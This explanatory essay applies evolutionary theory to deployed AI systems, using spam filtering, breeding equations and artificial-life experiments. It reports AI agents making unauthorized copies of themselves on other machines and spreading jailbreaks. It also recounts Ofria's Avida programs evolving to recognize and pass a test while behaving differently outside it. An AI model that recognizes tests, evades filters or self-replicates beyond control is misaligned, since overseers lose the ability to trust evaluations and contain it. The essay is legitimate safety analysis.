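# How filters and attackers can produce unplanned optimization among deployed AI systems

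## The question and the terms it needs

A spam filter is a program that reads incoming email and holds back the messages it classes as unwanted. It works on one message at a time and isn't designed to influence future spam. Spammers can see roughly which of their messages arrive, because some draw clicks or replies. They send the successful ones again, usually with changes, since an exact copy is easy to block. The filter removes part of this second batch, and the spammers build a third from the messages that got through. According to Scientific American's *Spam*, an extract from a history of junk email, statistical filters made failure so common that spammers had to send far more messages and write them more inventively. After enough rounds, the messages in circulation can pass the filter much more often than the early ones did. The filter's engineers wanted less spam and the spammers wanted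 sales, but together they can end up running a search for messages that beat filters, even if neither group set out to create one.

AI systems now meet many filters of this kind. Developers test models and discard those that fail, platforms ban accounts, customers switch assistants, and security software deletes malicious programs. Some systems get through each filter, and people or machines copy them. When can this process, with nobody steering it, produce AI behaviour that is capable (achieves difficult things) or persistent (hard to get rid of), and when does it only sort behaviour that already existed?

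Researchers have asked versions of this question about AI since 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described processes that lead to much the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps, as a group walking to a restaurant gets there whoever is in front. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argued that competition would expose AI systems to natural selection and that the systems that spread would tend to be selfish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, listed selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of interacting AI systems dangerous. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" that examines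 the technical and ecological conditions under which AI systems could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution (The Living Library reprints the abstract).

### The basic terms

A *variant* is one version of whatever people or machines are copying. In the spam case it is a message. In other cases it may be a program, a prompt (the text that instructs a model), a trained model, or the configuration of an agent (a model with tools that let it act on its own).

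A *filter* is anything that removes some variants and lets others through. Examples include software built for filtering, a safety test before release, a ban, and a customer's decision to cancel.

*Selection* is a change in how common different variants are, caused by differences in how well they survive or how often someone copies them. Suppose half of all spam offers pills and half offers loans, and a filter blocks most of the pill offers but few of the loan offers. Most of the spam that arrives will then offer loans, which is selection even though no message has improved.

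*Heritability* is the share of the differences between variants that passes on to their copies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a sender reuses a message word for word, the heritability of its wording is 1. An advantage that came from luck has a heritability of 0, even when the copying is exact. For example, if a message arrived only because the filter was offline for an hour, its copies will face a working filter and do no better than average.

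*Fitness* is the expected number of copies a variant leaves in its actual surroundings, regardless of what its makers wanted. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes an experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. Copying errors produced a mutant that resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, an hour of growth at those rates would leave about 42,000 mutant molecules for each ordinary one, if the raw materials held out. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

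High fitness also does not imply high quality. Hendrycks equates an AI system's fitness with how far it propagates, and points out that people can adopt a product because it is useful or merely because it appears useful. A chatbot that flatters its users might well end up with more copies than one that corrects them.

An *optimization process* reliably moves a system toward a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points, with or without a designer. We can test for one by disturbing it. If messages still end up passing the filter after we start from a different batch of spam or replace half the senders, the process optimizes for passing. A single round of filtering hardly qualifies, because its result can be no better than the best message already in the batch. *Cumulative selection* can produce better messages than any in the first batch, because each round starts from the survivors of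 the last and small gains add up.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin's essay reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation of its kind. They are:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
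3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, so that fitness itself is heritable.

While all three hold, Lewontin wrote, the population will undergo evolutionary change.

The list does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on Hendrycks's argument, accordingly treats natural selection as "substrate-neutral", meaning that it does not matter what the variants are made of. The list also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. One can therefore ask whether AI models are under selection without assuming that they breed or compete for scarce resources.

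AI models provide examples of each condition. Variation arises when developers fine-tune a base model, meaning they train it further, and so produce a large family of related but different models. On inheritance, *Darwin’s LLMs*, an essay by the blogger bturtel, notes that a pure copy of a model is identical to the original and that a modified one keeps most of its parent's traits unless the fine-tuning overwrites them. The essay illustrates differences in reproduction with Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where the most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

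Hendrycks reads the inheritance condition more loosely and calls it "retention". Under this reading, the condition holds even when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the company reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. It also holds when one system imitates another. This is a fair application of Lewontin's principle, which requires only a correlation. But this looser inheritance is probably also weaker. A company that imitates a rival's successful assistant will reproduce only some of what made it succeed, so heritability may be far below that of a direct file copy.

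The third condition requires *fitness* to be inherited, and a trait can be copied perfectly without passing on its advantage. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, works because the model's developer has never seen it. Once thousands of people copy it, the developer notices and blocks it, so the copies fail even though their wording is identical to the original's. Lewontin makes the related point that a population can reach a balance in which selection continues but parents' fitness no longer predicts that of their offspring, and evolutionary change stops.

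Philosophers still argue over whether the definition of selection should require heredity. *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) contends that selection does not need it. The example of the pills and the loans supports this, since the mix of messages changed in one pass without any copying. Heredity becomes necessary when changes have to carry over into the next round and accumulate, which is the case that matters for capable behaviour.

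The three conditions are therefore easy to meet, and web browsers meet them. Hendrycks uses browsers as an example of evolution outside biology: Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology underlying Chrome. But engineers designed each new version. Lewontin's conditions can all hold in a population that people are deliberately improving, so meeting them does not show that selection caused the improvement.

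### Three sources of adapted behaviour

Behaviour that suits its surroundings can come from undesigned selection, deliberate optimization by developers or attackers, or abilities the model already had when its training ended. These causes can look the same from outside, and a real case often involves more than one.

AI-written spam is a good example. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the security company Barracuda's account of research it did with university partners, reports that AI-written emails were typically more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. These features probably help the emails get past filters, but they come from training rather than from the filters, since a trained language model writes clean English at its first attempt.

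The company also reports that attackers appear to use AI to test which wordings get past defences and draw more clicks, a practice marketers call A/B testing. This is deliberate optimization, in which a person sets the goal and reads the results. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, lists the same practice among the study's findings. Wang also quotes lead author Wei Hao as saying that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

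Undesigned selection would account for the remainder. Some templates presumably spread because the others made no money and their senders gave up, without anyone comparing the templates. The researchers set out to estimate how much malicious email AI had written, and such an estimate cannot show how large the remainder is.

The same care is needed with AI agents that copy themselves. In *Reply to Boudry*, part of a later exchange about their paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They find this alarming because it could lead to uncontrolled evolution, but they say it is "not yet a consequence of evolution". An agent can learn enough about computers in training to copy itself, even if it has no self-copying ancestors.

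Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures differently, as forces that shape the evolution of biological or artificial systems by influencing how they adapt to their environment. Under that definition, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors, is the most salient pressure on today's leading models. They compare gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and consider the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to use, copy or ban models closer to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Only these choices select among variants in the sense that applies to spam. Gradient descent is a tool of deliberate optimization, and it produces trained ability.

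Their report also separates selection from competition, since rivals can compete fiercely even where nothing can adapt. It distinguishes unwanted dispositions, such as vengefulness or dishonesty, from unwanted capabilities. Competition among AI systems can produce these dispositions, but a model can also pick them up from human writing and feedback.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), described by Hammond and colleagues, shows how much the behavior of a population of AI agents can depend on the starting model. Groups of agents played a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to be selfish although everyone does better if all cooperate. Agents in later generations could inherit strategies that had succeeded earlier. Groups built on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time across generations. Groups built on OpenAI's GPT-4 began at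 around 70 percent and declined, and those built on Google's Gemini were often below 60 percent. All three populations had inheritance and selection, so the natural explanation for the different outcomes is what the models had learned in training. The ranking itself is of little current interest because these were 2024 models.

Some observations help distinguish training, deliberate optimization and undesigned selection. If an ability comes from training, a fresh copy of the model will show it in the first round, before any filtering. Deliberate optimization needs someone who compares results, and it should stall when that person stops. Undesigned selection leaves a line of ancestors, each on average slightly better at getting through the filter than the one before, and the direction of improvement shifts when the filter changes. Such a shift is weak evidence by itself, because a diligent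 attacker also reacts to a new filter.

### Four questions to ask of a case

When someone reports that some AI behaviour has "evolved", a reader can ask what people or machines copy, what varies among the copies, what removes some of them, and who chooses.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a similar check for regulators. Regulators would check whether an AI system can start new instances of itself, and whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next. They would also check whether anything rewrites or merges these, and whether rewards, market success or evasion affects which versions last. Fifth, they would check whether the system has access to the outside world, for instance through web browsers or cloud computing accounts. Selection can happen without such access, as in a closed simulation, but access affects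 how far a successful variant can spread and how much harm it can do.

Here is how the four questions apply to some typical cases:

| Case | What people or machines copy | What varies | What removes it | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam template | The text of a message | Wording, layout, offer | Email filters; recipients who ignore it | Senders decide what to resend, filter makers what to block |
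| Openly shared model | The model's internal numbers | Further training; merging with other models | Lack of interest; removal from the hosting site | Developers who download and adapt it |
| A company's AI agent | Its instructions, memory and tools | Edits by staff or by the agent | Failed tests; complaints | The company |
| Agent that copies itself between machines | The model with its code and instructions | Copying errors; changes the agent makes | Security software; owners who shut machines down | No single person or organization |

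How worrying a case is often depends on the last column. Müller and colleagues distinguish *breeder* settings, in which people set the criteria and control which AI variants reproduce, from *ecosystem* settings, in which copying and survival depend on an open environment that nobody controls. Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is, but he agrees that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

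Spam fits neither setting neatly. As in breeding, a person, or a program acting for one, decides what to send. But there are many senders, each controls a small part of the traffic, and filter makers work against all of them. A sender who repeats whatever sold last week is choosing messages for their sales, but also unintentionally helps select for messages that get past filters.

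## The arithmetic of repeated filtering

A sender who reuses last week's successful messages gains little in any single week. Suppose each message has a score for how well it gets past filters, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the first batch's average. If a filter passes the top 10% of messages, the survivors average 1.755. If it passes only the top 1%, they average 2.665. Making the filter ten times stricter raises the survivors' average by less than one standard deviation because very high scores are so rare. Repeating the filter ten times can raise scores far more, as long as each new batch is copied from the survivors and inherits part of what made them succeed.

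### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of a round of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives it as:

response = heritability × selection differential, or *R* = *h*²*S*

- *S*, the selection differential, is the average score of the survivors minus the average score of the whole batch they came from.
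- *h*² is the heritability, from 0 to 1. The square is a historical convention, and there is no need to square the number again.
- *R*, the response, is the average score of the next batch minus that of the last one.

If a filter keeps the best 100 of a batch of 1,000 variants, *S* is 1.755. Each survivor leaves ten copies, so the next batch also has 1,000. If the survivors' scores were due entirely to luck, *h*² is 0 and the next batch averages 0, like the first, so the filter could run for years without improving the variants.

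If *h*² is 0.5, the next batch averages about 0.88. If the copies differ from one another as much as the originals did, the second round adds another 0.88, and ten rounds raise the average by about 8.8 standard deviations.

A random draw from the original distribution has about a 7 in 10¹⁹ chance of scoring that high, so reaching that score once would take more than 10¹⁸ draws on average. The ten rounds used only 10,000 trials, and the best of 10,000 random draws would typically score about 3.9. Repetition helps because a variant in the tenth round needs to beat only its own batch, which already averages 7.9.

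Breeders have produced changes on this scale. Hill describes a 2001 trial in which eight-week-old chickens of a 1957 breed averaged 0.81 kg, while modern commercial chickens of the same age averaged 3.95 kg. Researchers in Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896, and oil content was still rising in the high-oil lines after 100 generations.

### Where the example is too generous

The example assumes that the filter always keeps the top 10%, however good the batch has become. Many real filters have a fixed bar instead. Suppose the bar stays at 1.28, the score that 10% of the first batch exceeded, and nothing else changes. By the fourth round more than two thirds of the variants pass, so passing reveals little about a variant. After ten rounds 93% pass, and the average has risen by 2.8 standard deviations rather than 8.8. A static filter mostly selects for variants that just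 about beat it, so someone has to keep raising the bar to drive variants much further.

It also assumes that scores can rise forever. The Illinois lines selected for *low* oil stopped responding as their oil content approached 0%, and a message's chance of arriving can't exceed 100%.

The breeder's equation also assumes a straight-line relationship between parents and copies. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the equation depends strongly on a normal distribution of the parents' inherited values, which nobody can observe directly. The prediction can fail even in a careful experiment. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* tracked the ancestry of more than 5,000 fish over eight generations, including six rounds of selection, and the response did not match the researchers' prediction.

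Finally, the example treats the score as the only thing that matters. Hill notes that intensive breeding for yield reduced fertility in dairy cows and weakened the legs of poultry, and that breeders then had to select on those traits too. Similarly, a spam message bland enough to pass every filter may also fail to sell anything, in which case its sender will drop it.

### The Price equation

The breeder's equation lumps together everything that happens between parent and copy. A more general formula, which George Price derived while working in London, separates selection from the rest. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it in the following form:

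change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

- *z* is the value of some trait, such as a message's score.
- *w* is relative fitness: the number of copies a variant leaves, divided by the average number for the batch.
- Δ*z* is the average trait value of a variant's copies minus the variant's own value.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when variants with a higher *z* tend to leave more copies. This is the *selection term*.
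- E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average of *w* times Δ*z* over the whole batch. It captures systematic differences between variants and their copies, and is the *transmission term*.

In the ten-round example, *w* is 10 for each of the 100 survivors and 0 for the other 900. The selection term is therefore 1.755, the same as *S*. Copies score 0.88 lower than their parents on average, so the transmission term is −0.88 and the average score rises by 0.88. If the differences in score are due entirely to luck, the transmission term is −1.755 and cancels the selection term.

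Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore stops if the variants become identical or if the trait stops affecting how many copies they leave.

The Price equation is true by definition, which limits its use as evidence. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's statement that the team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection.

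*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the Price equation to derive a single formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and Adam, a common method for training neural networks. In each case, the slope of performance pushes the system, and a second quantity sets how far it moves in each direction. In evolution, that quantity is the available variation. This generality is a strength, but it is also a problem when studying AI. If the same equation describes both a population of spam messages and a deliberate training run, we can't determine whether anyone designed the improvement by fitting the equation to data.

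### Variation runs out

Suppose the copies in the ten-round example are perfect and nobody edits them. The filter keeps 100 of the original 1,000 variants in the first round, only copies of the best ten in the second, and only copies of the best one in the third. All the messages are then identical, with a score of about 3.2, the typical best of 1,000 random draws, so the remaining seven rounds do not raise the score.

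In animals and plants, variation lasts longer because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. Hill's rule of thumb is that, for traits that depend on very many genes, the starting variation can yield a total response of about 2*N*ₑ times the response in an early generation. *N*ₑ is the *effective population size*, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to later generations. Real populations often stop responding earlier. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit flies that researchers bred for resistance or sensitivity to alcohol. After 25 generations, the resistant lines lasted about 18 minutes in an alcohol test and the sensitive lines lasted under 3. Over the next ten generations, the lines showed almost no further response.

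Dividing a population into isolated groups can also limit how far selection improves it. *Strategies to Assure Optimal Trade-Offs Among Competing Objectives for the Genetic Improvement* compared ways of breeding soybeans. In isolated family groups, selection reached half of its eventual gain in about 2.4 cycles and levelled off at 16.5% of the founders' maximum potential. In a single pooled population, it took about 9.6 cycles to reach half of its eventual gain but levelled off at 58%. By analogy, spammers who trade templates should be able to improve them for longer than spammers who work alone, because a sender who has run out of ideas can borrow someone else's.

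New variation can also come from mutation. Hill estimates that mutation typically adds only about 0.1% of heritability per generation. A language model asked to reword a message adds far more, so variation in wording is now easy to produce, but variation in the underlying offer or attack may still be scarce.

### Chance swamps small advantages

A better variant can disappear by chance while it has few copies. As a rough rule, selection reliably favours only advantages larger than one divided by the effective population size.

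In a population of 50 prompts, a new prompt that leaves 1% more copies per round than its rivals has a 3.1% chance of eventually replacing all the others, according to a standard formula from population genetics. A new prompt with no advantage has a 2% chance. In a population of 10,000, the chances are about 2% and 0.01%, so the better prompt is about 200 times as likely to take over, although most new prompts with this advantage still vanish. A small advantage therefore has much more influence on which agent configuration takes over in a market with thousands of them than in a company comparing a handful.

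Strong selection can change a trait even in a small population. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* describes how researchers bred mice for long shinbones, using only 14 to 16 pairs per generation. The bones lengthened steadily, even though the effective population size was only 46. At generation 17, the mice were still far from the limit, which was expected at around generation 90.

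### Copying errors

Variants need some errors or edits to improve, but too many destroy the gains from selection. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the *error threshold*, in a 1971 model of self-copying molecules.

In *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) work through a simple case in which each variant is a string of 100 symbols and one "master" string reproduces ten times as fast as every other string. If each symbol has a probability *q* of changing during copying, a fraction (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰ of the master's copies are perfect. Because the master has a tenfold advantage, it can maintain its share of the population only if at least one copy in ten is perfect. This gives a critical error rate of about 2.3% per symbol. Above that rate, the population becomes a nearly random mix of strings, even though the master still reproduces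 ten times as fast as any other.

Longer strings must be copied more accurately. With the same tenfold advantage, a string of 1,000 symbols can tolerate an error rate of only about 0.23%. But Bratus and colleagues warn that the formula holds only when one string is much fitter than all the others and the others are equally unfit. For some other patterns of fitness, there is no threshold.

The limit is also looser when some changes are harmless. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, studied RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. For one of them, the critical error rate was 4.2% if every symbol had to be right, but 14.4% if the molecule only had to keep its folded shape. Ordinary prose should also tolerate some changes, since a spam message usually still works with a different adjective, but computer code tolerates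 far fewer.

A recent experiment with language models shows how easily a small error can break code. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes very small models that reproduce by writing out a program, which trains a new model to write out the same program. The simplest version was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, which implies about one wrong byte in 5,000. The other 17 all failed to work. In one case, the model had garbled the file name for saving its offspring. When Hintze added comments, which the computer copies but never runs, a harmless error appeared in them, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

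As Hintze notes, a model that replicates by copying its file of weights (its internal numbers) makes no errors and therefore can't evolve. Selection tends to favour more accurate copying because most mutations do harm, though organisms never reach the perfect accuracy that software can. An AI agent that copies itself exactly will accumulate improvements only if something else changes, such as its instructions, memory or further training.

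Copying can be too accurate even when it is imperfect. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) finds a "fidelity catastrophe" in finite populations, in which accurate copying leaves the population clustered around one of several variants, not necessarily the best. The range of error rates that are neither too low nor too high shrinks to nothing when the possible variants far outnumber the existing copies, as they always do for texts and programs.

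### Filters that move

So far the filter has rewarded the same thing in every round. In 1993, Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled a population adapting to a moving target, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the analysis in 1995. The population lags behind the target, and selection strengthens as the lag grows, until the population moves as fast as the target. But a larger lag also kills more of the population, so if the target moves too fast, the population dies out before it can match the target's speed.

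Suppose a variant's chance of passing the filter is highest at one particular score and falls off on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Scores again have a standard deviation of 1, and heritability is 0.5. By the breeder's equation, each round then closes one twentieth of the gap between the variants' average score and the score most likely to pass.

If the favourite score moves by 0.1 per round, the gap settles at 2 and about 78% of variants still pass. If it moves by 0.5, the gap grows toward 10, where fewer than 1% would pass. When each survivor can leave at most ten copies, the population needs at least 10% to pass, so the fastest change it can survive is about 0.34 standard deviations per round. Halving the heritability halves this limit. Bürger and Lynch also allowed for small populations and random fluctuations, which lower the limit further.

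A filter doesn't have to change much if it changes unpredictably. When it rewards formal messages one week and casual ones the next, each round undoes the previous one. The filter's speed should be measured per round of copying rather than per day. A filter updated weekly changes quickly compared with a sender who writes one campaign a month, but slowly compared with a program that tests a thousand messages an hour.

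### Inherited learning and directed search

So far we have treated changes in copies as random. Changes can also be directed at improvement, as when a spammer works out why a message failed or a language model rewrites it, and later copies can inherit them. Such changes make the transmission term in the Price equation positive, so the average can rise even when every variant leaves the same number of copies.

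*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much faster this can be. Each individual chooses between two actions. In every generation, the environment favours one action for everyone. Those who chose it leave offspring and the rest leave none. An individual inherits only a probability of choosing the first action. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when this probability matches how often the environment favours that action, because a lineage that always makes the same choice dies out the first time it is wrong. Lo and Zhao measure poor adaptation by "growth regret", the expected growth (on a logarithmic scale) that a lineage loses by having the wrong probability.

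In their numerical example, the environment used to favour the first action 40% of the time and suddenly favours it 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already has the right probability. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, inherited behaviour never changes, and the population improves only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
- In *Lamarckian* evolution, the poorly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result.
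- In *agent-directed* evolution, that lineage first generates one or more variants of itself. Each closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

| | Generations until regret falls to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

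Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. At the growth rates in the example, it needs about 114 generations to become half of the population, a wait that learning avoids. If no member of the population had the right behaviour at the start, it would never appear, because the model has no mutation.

These ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. Every variant in the agent-directed case moves in the right direction, whereas most random mutations do harm. Lamarckian evolution is sure to have the faster long-run rate only if learning closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. The model also assumes that the environment changes only once. It gives a good reason to expect directed change to be much faster than blind selection, but no way to estimate how much faster it would be for real AI systems.

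Searching more variants has diminishing returns. If a single attempt can close almost the whole gap, the benefit keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of variants. On harder problems, the benefit approaches a ceiling.

Search can also lead quickly to the wrong goal. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator with a mistaken target. The agents approach that target as quickly as they would the right one, and generating more variants gets them there sooner. Natural selection depends on actual survival, so it eventually corrects the population by favouring the lineage that was right all along, but this can take very long if the error is small. Similarly, a spammer who tests messages against an outdated copy of a filter sees the test results keep improving while the real filter goes on blocking messages.

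In both of the faster mechanisms, learning and search determine the long-run pace of adaptation, and selection matters less as the lineages become more alike. So if attackers adapt to a new filter within a few rounds, that is a sign that a person or program is directing the changes.

### Conditions to measure

Lewontin's three conditions say whether selection can cause evolutionary change at all. For gains to accumulate over many rounds, these quantities matter as well:

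1. Heritability under the actual filter is above zero. To estimate it, add up the selection differentials and the responses over several rounds and plot one against the other; the slope is the heritability. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* did this for ten generations of a small plant, measuring each response against an unselected control population.
2. The spread of scores among new copies does not shrink from round to round.
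3. The typical advantage of a better variant, in extra copies per round, is larger than one divided by the effective population size.
4. After subtracting copies that errors have ruined, the best variants still leave more working copies than their rivals, and at least one each on average.
5. Copies of last round's survivors pass the current filter more often than a fresh, unselected batch does.

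## What selection has produced in populations of programs

Since about 1990, researchers have run selection experiments on computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. In most of these experiments, the researchers design and start a simulated computer but don't choose which programs survive. They can save every ancestor and undo any mutation, which nobody can do with spam, so they can often say exactly how a behaviour arose.

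### Tierra: parasites from a single flipped bit

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer for evolving programs. Ray, a biologist, wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself and put it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Its descendants competed for memory and for processor time, which the system gave out in short turns. When memory was about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs. It mostly deleted the oldest, though making errors moved a program closer to deletion. The system also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It did not score the programs or steer them toward a target.

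Another important rule let a program read and run code anywhere in memory but write only to its own blocks.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and Ray worked out how a single mutation could produce one. Programs in Tierra locate code by searching for short patterns that serve as labels. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turns the label for the copying routine into the label that marks the end of the program. The mutated program measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring have no copying routine. But their search for one continues into neighbouring memory, and they can run a neighbour's routine. Since they are shorter than their hosts, they also copy faster.

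Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites and dominated the memory for long periods, until a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs became "hyper-parasites". A parasite that ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine never regained control of its processor, which went on to copy the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were closely related, and some of their descendants could copy themselves only when they sat next to similar programs. Cheats then evolved that exploited this cooperation.

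Ray had designed none of these strategies. At first, a program's fitness depended on how efficiently it copied itself, but soon it also depended on the other programs. Still, parasitism was very easy to reach, because it took only one flipped bit and every program's code was open to its neighbours.

### Avida: complex functions need steps that pay

Avida, a later system of the same kind, adds tasks. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to test whether selection could assemble a function far too complicated to appear in one step.

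Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the rest were blanks. A program earned extra processing time, and so copied itself faster, if it read binary numbers and output the correct result of a logical operation. Nine operations earned rewards. The easiest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-digit binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits match. The instruction set contained only one logical operation, NAND, and EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

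So people decided which tasks paid, and how much. They did not decide how a program should perform them or which programs left copies.

The function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, it appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation immediately before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

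When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler operations, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%, against 46% with all the rewards), a difference that could be chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. Those populations tried more programs, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million, but there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so the extra tries hardly matter. The 50 failures show that EQU is much harder to reach without the smaller rewards, but not that it is unreachable, since a true success rate of 5% would produce that result fairly often.

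One could object that the experiment was rigged, because the researchers rewarded the very steps that lead to EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is fair, but it means we can't learn from the experiment how often such steps exist outside the laboratory. For a real filter, we need to ask whether partial success brings any benefit. A spam message that gets past one company's filter but not another's still reaches some inboxes, so its sender has a reason to copy it. If an attack achieves nothing until ten separate parts all work, selection doesn't favor incomplete versions of it.

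### A test that selected for test recognition

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, reported the clearest known case of a filter producing test recognition with no intention behind it. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers.

Ofria was studying whether evolving programs become more robust to mutations when the mutation rate is high. But the programs could also evolve to perform tasks that earned processing time, and the resulting gains in speed would obscure any gains in robustness. So he tried to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

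Copying rates held steady for a while, as Ofria expected. Then they began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they recognized those inputs. They seemed dead during the test, although they copied quickly in the main population, where inputs varied.

This could happen without any program having a notion of a test. Programs already read inputs to perform tasks, so their behaviour could easily come to depend on which inputs they received. The system deleted mutants that were fast on all inputs, while those that were slow on all inputs survived the test but left few copies. The most successful mutants were slow on the test inputs and fast on all others, and the filter had removed most of their fast competitors.

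Ofria next changed the test to draw random inputs from the same distribution as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Programs now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half the time has an even chance of skipping it during the test and surviving. It then gets the extra speed whenever it performs the task in the main population.

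The trick carried an even chance of deletion, but the system tested programs only when they mutated, so exact copies of a survivor faced no further test. If the trick yielded 10% more copies per generation, a lineage of exact copies would make up for the initial risk within eight generations.

Finally, Ofria had the system track copying rates along each line of descent and delete, in real time, any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. This worked because the system now measured the same behaviour that determined how many copies a program left, so a program could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test.

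The account doesn't include the number of runs or any measured rates, so we can't say how often this would happen or how quickly. But the explanation is convincing, because each change to the filter had the effect we would expect if the explanation were right. Language models that recognize tests are harder to interpret because, unlike Ofria's programs, they were trained on text, including text about testing.

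### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida start from a program that a person wrote to copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random bytes. Its standard simulation held 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each. Each string was a program in BFF, which is a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language and treats only ten of the 256 possible byte values as instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in half again. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner, but the system itself never scored or copied the strings.

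Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. They also arose without background mutation, in other programming languages, and in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest hand-written self-copying program is much longer than in the other languages.

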